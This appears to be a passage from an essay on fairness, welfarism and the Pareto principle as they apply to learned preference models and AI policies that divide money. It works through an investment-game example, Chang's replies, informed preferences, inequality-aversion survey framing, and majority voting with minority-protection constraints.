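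A two-player version of the investment game shows the conflict. Each player starts with 10 coins, contributions to the fund are multiplied by 1.6, and both players care only about how many coins they end up with. An assessor adds up the final coins, then subtracts anything a player receives from the fund beyond 1.6 times her own contribution, because she did not earn it.

| Case | Contributions | Paid from the fund | Final coins | Score |
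|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 5 and 5 | 8 and 8 | 13 and 13 | 26 |
| Unequal effort | 10 and 0 | 13 and 3 | 13 and 13 | 23 |
| Unequal effort, plus a bonus coin each | 10 and 0 | 13 and 3 | 14 and 14 | 25 |

Each player ends up with 13 coins in both of the first two cases, but the second case scores lower because one player receives 3 coins she did not earn. Giving each player a bonus coin in the second case raises its score by only 2, so the assessor still prefers the first case, even though both players would rather have 14 coins than 13.

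The general argument has the same steps:

1. If a method is not welfarist, it must give different scores to some pair of outcomes that are equally good for every individual.
2. Take the outcome with the lower score and give everyone a little more of something they all want.
3. If the score changes continuously with the amount of that good, a small enough gift leaves it below the other outcome's score.
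4. Everyone now prefers the outcome with the lower score.

The theorem allows rewards for effort. A welfarist can favour them because they encourage people to contribute, or because people enjoy seeing effort rewarded. The conflict is also avoided by the Norwegian business students' fairness principles, which divide a fixed sum without waste. It arises when desert counts for its own sake and the comparison includes outcomes that are better for everyone.

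*The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000), a reply to earlier versions of the argument, describes two ways to avoid the conflict. One is to use fairness only as a tiebreaker. In the investment example, an assessor could rank outcomes by total coins and consider desert only when the totals are equal. She would then prefer equal effort to unequal effort at 13 coins each, but would prefer 14 coins each to either. This ranking satisfies the Pareto principle but violates continuity, since a tiny gain in coins can reverse it. Desert also has very little influence, because exact ties are rare.

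Chang's other solution treats fairness as a right that people can waive. The policy chooses the fairest outcome unless everyone prefers some alternative. Both players would accept the undeserved payment in return for the bonus coin, so they would waive that right. If only one of them gained from the change, the other could insist on fairness. Desert has much more influence under this solution than it would as a tiebreaker, but the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available.

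Chang illustrates this with a puzzle by the economist Amartya Sen about a book that a prudish person would rather nobody read. If someone has to read it, the prude would rather read it himself than let a second person enjoy it, and the second person also prefers that the prude read it. The prude has a right not to read the book, so "nobody reads it" normally ranks above "the prude reads it". But if the second person can read it and has a right to, the prude would rather waive his own right than let that happen, and the ranking reverses. Kaplow and Shavell call it absurd for the ranking of two options to depend in this way on which other options are available. They also object that the tiniest saving in administrative costs could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone agrees to it, including those treated unfairly.

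Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the theorem for a society with one fixed set of individual preferences, but pointed out that social choice theorists usually define welfarism more strictly. Under that definition, the same ranking of welfare levels must apply whatever preferences people have, and deriving this from the Pareto principle requires further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but called the point irrelevant, because the fairness principles they were criticizing use information other than welfare even within a single society. By then, the two sides disagreed less about the mathematics than about whether the theorem's conditions are reasonable.

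Many fitted preference models meet those conditions. They score each outcome separately, regardless of which others are available, and the scores change smoothly with the payoffs. If such a model has learned to weight desert for its own sake, it will rank some outcome above one that is better for everyone, provided it can score a wide enough range of outcomes. A developer who wants to keep desert but avoid this result could use the model to find the fairest option, then check whether another option is better for everyone. That check can't be part of the score, because it requires comparing options.

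### Predicting people and deciding for them

A model that predicts how people play ultimatum games should reproduce rejections, because people do reject offers. But a policy that divides money for other people needs more justification than a match with human choices, because the fact that people make a choice doesn't show that it is good for those affected.

Most of economics uses actual preferences, but Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that welfare economics and ethics should use informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, a man with pneumonia wants drug B because he wrongly believes it works better than drug A, so his informed preference is for drug A. An accurate model would predict that he asks for B, but a policy that served his interests would give him A.

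By this standard, the few students in Berlin who passed up an option that was best for everyone, including themselves, probably made a mistake. It is much harder to call it a mistake when a responder who understands the game still rejects $2. Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, so a developer cannot collect them as training data. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then try to reconstruct people's true preferences. This approach assumes that each person has coherent preferences underneath the mistakes, which may not be true.

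Empirical social choice, which studies what people consider just, offers another kind of evidence. Researchers describe a distribution problem to people with no stake in it and ask for the fairest answer, as Herreiner and Puppe did in Bonn. In an early example, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel's 1984 paper *On Dividing Justly*, respondents divided the same fruit differently depending on whether the recipients' benefits came from meeting needs or satisfying tastes. If these judgements are sound, they count against welfarism, because the numbers describing the benefits were the same in both cases. Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert's 2012 book *Empirical Social Choice* reviews later research.

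Such judgements can count against an axiom because the main reason for accepting an axiom is also a judgement, that it sounds right in general terms. If people still reject what it implies in a specific case after careful thought, the axiom may be at fault. But a quick answer to a questionnaire is weak evidence of careful thought. When students in Bonn chose equal benefits that left all three recipients worse off, their choice would have been stronger evidence against weak efficiency if they had stood by it after someone pointed out the loss. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral intuitions develop for ordinary situations and may mislead us in unusual ones. Chang replies that this possibility doesn't show that an intuition is wrong in any particular case.

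Judgements may also depend on how researchers present the question. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025) discuss the coefficient of inequality aversion, η (eta), a standard measure. With incomes as the utilities and equal weights, η corresponds to a power mean with p = 1 − η, so a higher η gives more priority to the poor. They cite surveys in which η averaged 2.9 among students and 3.27 in Ontario.

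Researchers usually explain the coefficient by asking how much we may take from one person to give a dollar to someone half as rich. Fleurbaey and Zambrano instead imagine two people with equal incomes, one of whom could become limitlessly rich at the other's expense, and ask how much of the other's income we should protect.

| η | Most we may take to give $1 to someone half as rich | Share of income protected |
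|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 0% |
| 2 | $4 | 50% |
| 3 | $8 | 71% |

The middle column applies to very small transfers, where a coefficient of 3 may look extreme because $7 of every $8 is lost. In the last column, the same coefficient only prevents anyone from losing more than 29 percent of her income, however much another person gains, while a coefficient of 1 would allow her to lose everything. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect their question to push people towards higher values. They infer this from how the numbers look, so it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

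If they are right, a survey's wording could change what a learned policy does. For example, a power mean ranks incomes of 4 and 10 above incomes of 6 and 6 when η is 1, but below them when η is 3. A test of strict efficiency or anonymity would not reveal the change, because the power mean passes at both values of η.

### Majority approval as a standard

Developers could avoid judging individual preferences and principles by letting people vote. Koster and colleagues present this as an advantage of their investment-game policy, since researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, no longer have to choose an objective for each problem. Voting also respects unanimity, because if everyone prefers one rule to another and votes accordingly, the preferred rule wins.

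It gives much less protection to people who are outvoted, a problem that Koster and colleagues call the "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in real income distributions. That is a reasonable answer to the concern that the rich will exploit the poor, but it does not help a poor minority, or a rich player whom the majority treats unfairly. In the investment game, the head player can stop contributing, which limits how much the others can take from her, but many real minorities have no such leverage.

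The policy's anonymity does not solve the problem either. An anonymous policy could still learn to pay little to whoever has the largest endowment or, in another setting, to disadvantage people with an unusual need. A vote also counts the same whatever the voter's motive, so a policy that wins votes by satisfying spite gets the same reward as one that wins them by being fair.

Koster and colleagues suggest that a developer could change the objective by combining votes with a constraint that encourages fairness or protects particular groups, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. They say they are neither for nor against this, but that their method allows it.

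Suppose policy X would win 75 percent of the votes but leave one player 5 coins below some minimum, while policy Y would win 60 percent and leave nobody below it. A hard constraint rules out X. A soft constraint subtracts points from a policy's vote percentage for each missing coin. At 2 points per coin, X scores 65 and still beats Y, but at 4 it scores 55 and loses.

Someone has to choose the minimum and the size of the penalty, and voting was supposed to take that kind of decision away from researchers. A minimum meant to protect minorities could also protect people who contribute little, at everyone else's expense. If nobody may finish a round with less than her endowment, a player who contributes 4 of her 10 coins must get at least 4 back. The trained policy gives such players almost nothing, which may be part of how it gets people to contribute.

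Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers using votes must also decide whom to sample and how to combine their preferences. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, developing better voting rules and letting people deliberate before they decide. Deliberation might help with misunderstandings. In the investment game, players rated the trained policy as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, although equal shares is the simplest rule. But deliberation cannot guarantee agreement, and if the players then vote on the minimum itself, the majority decides how much protection the minority gets.
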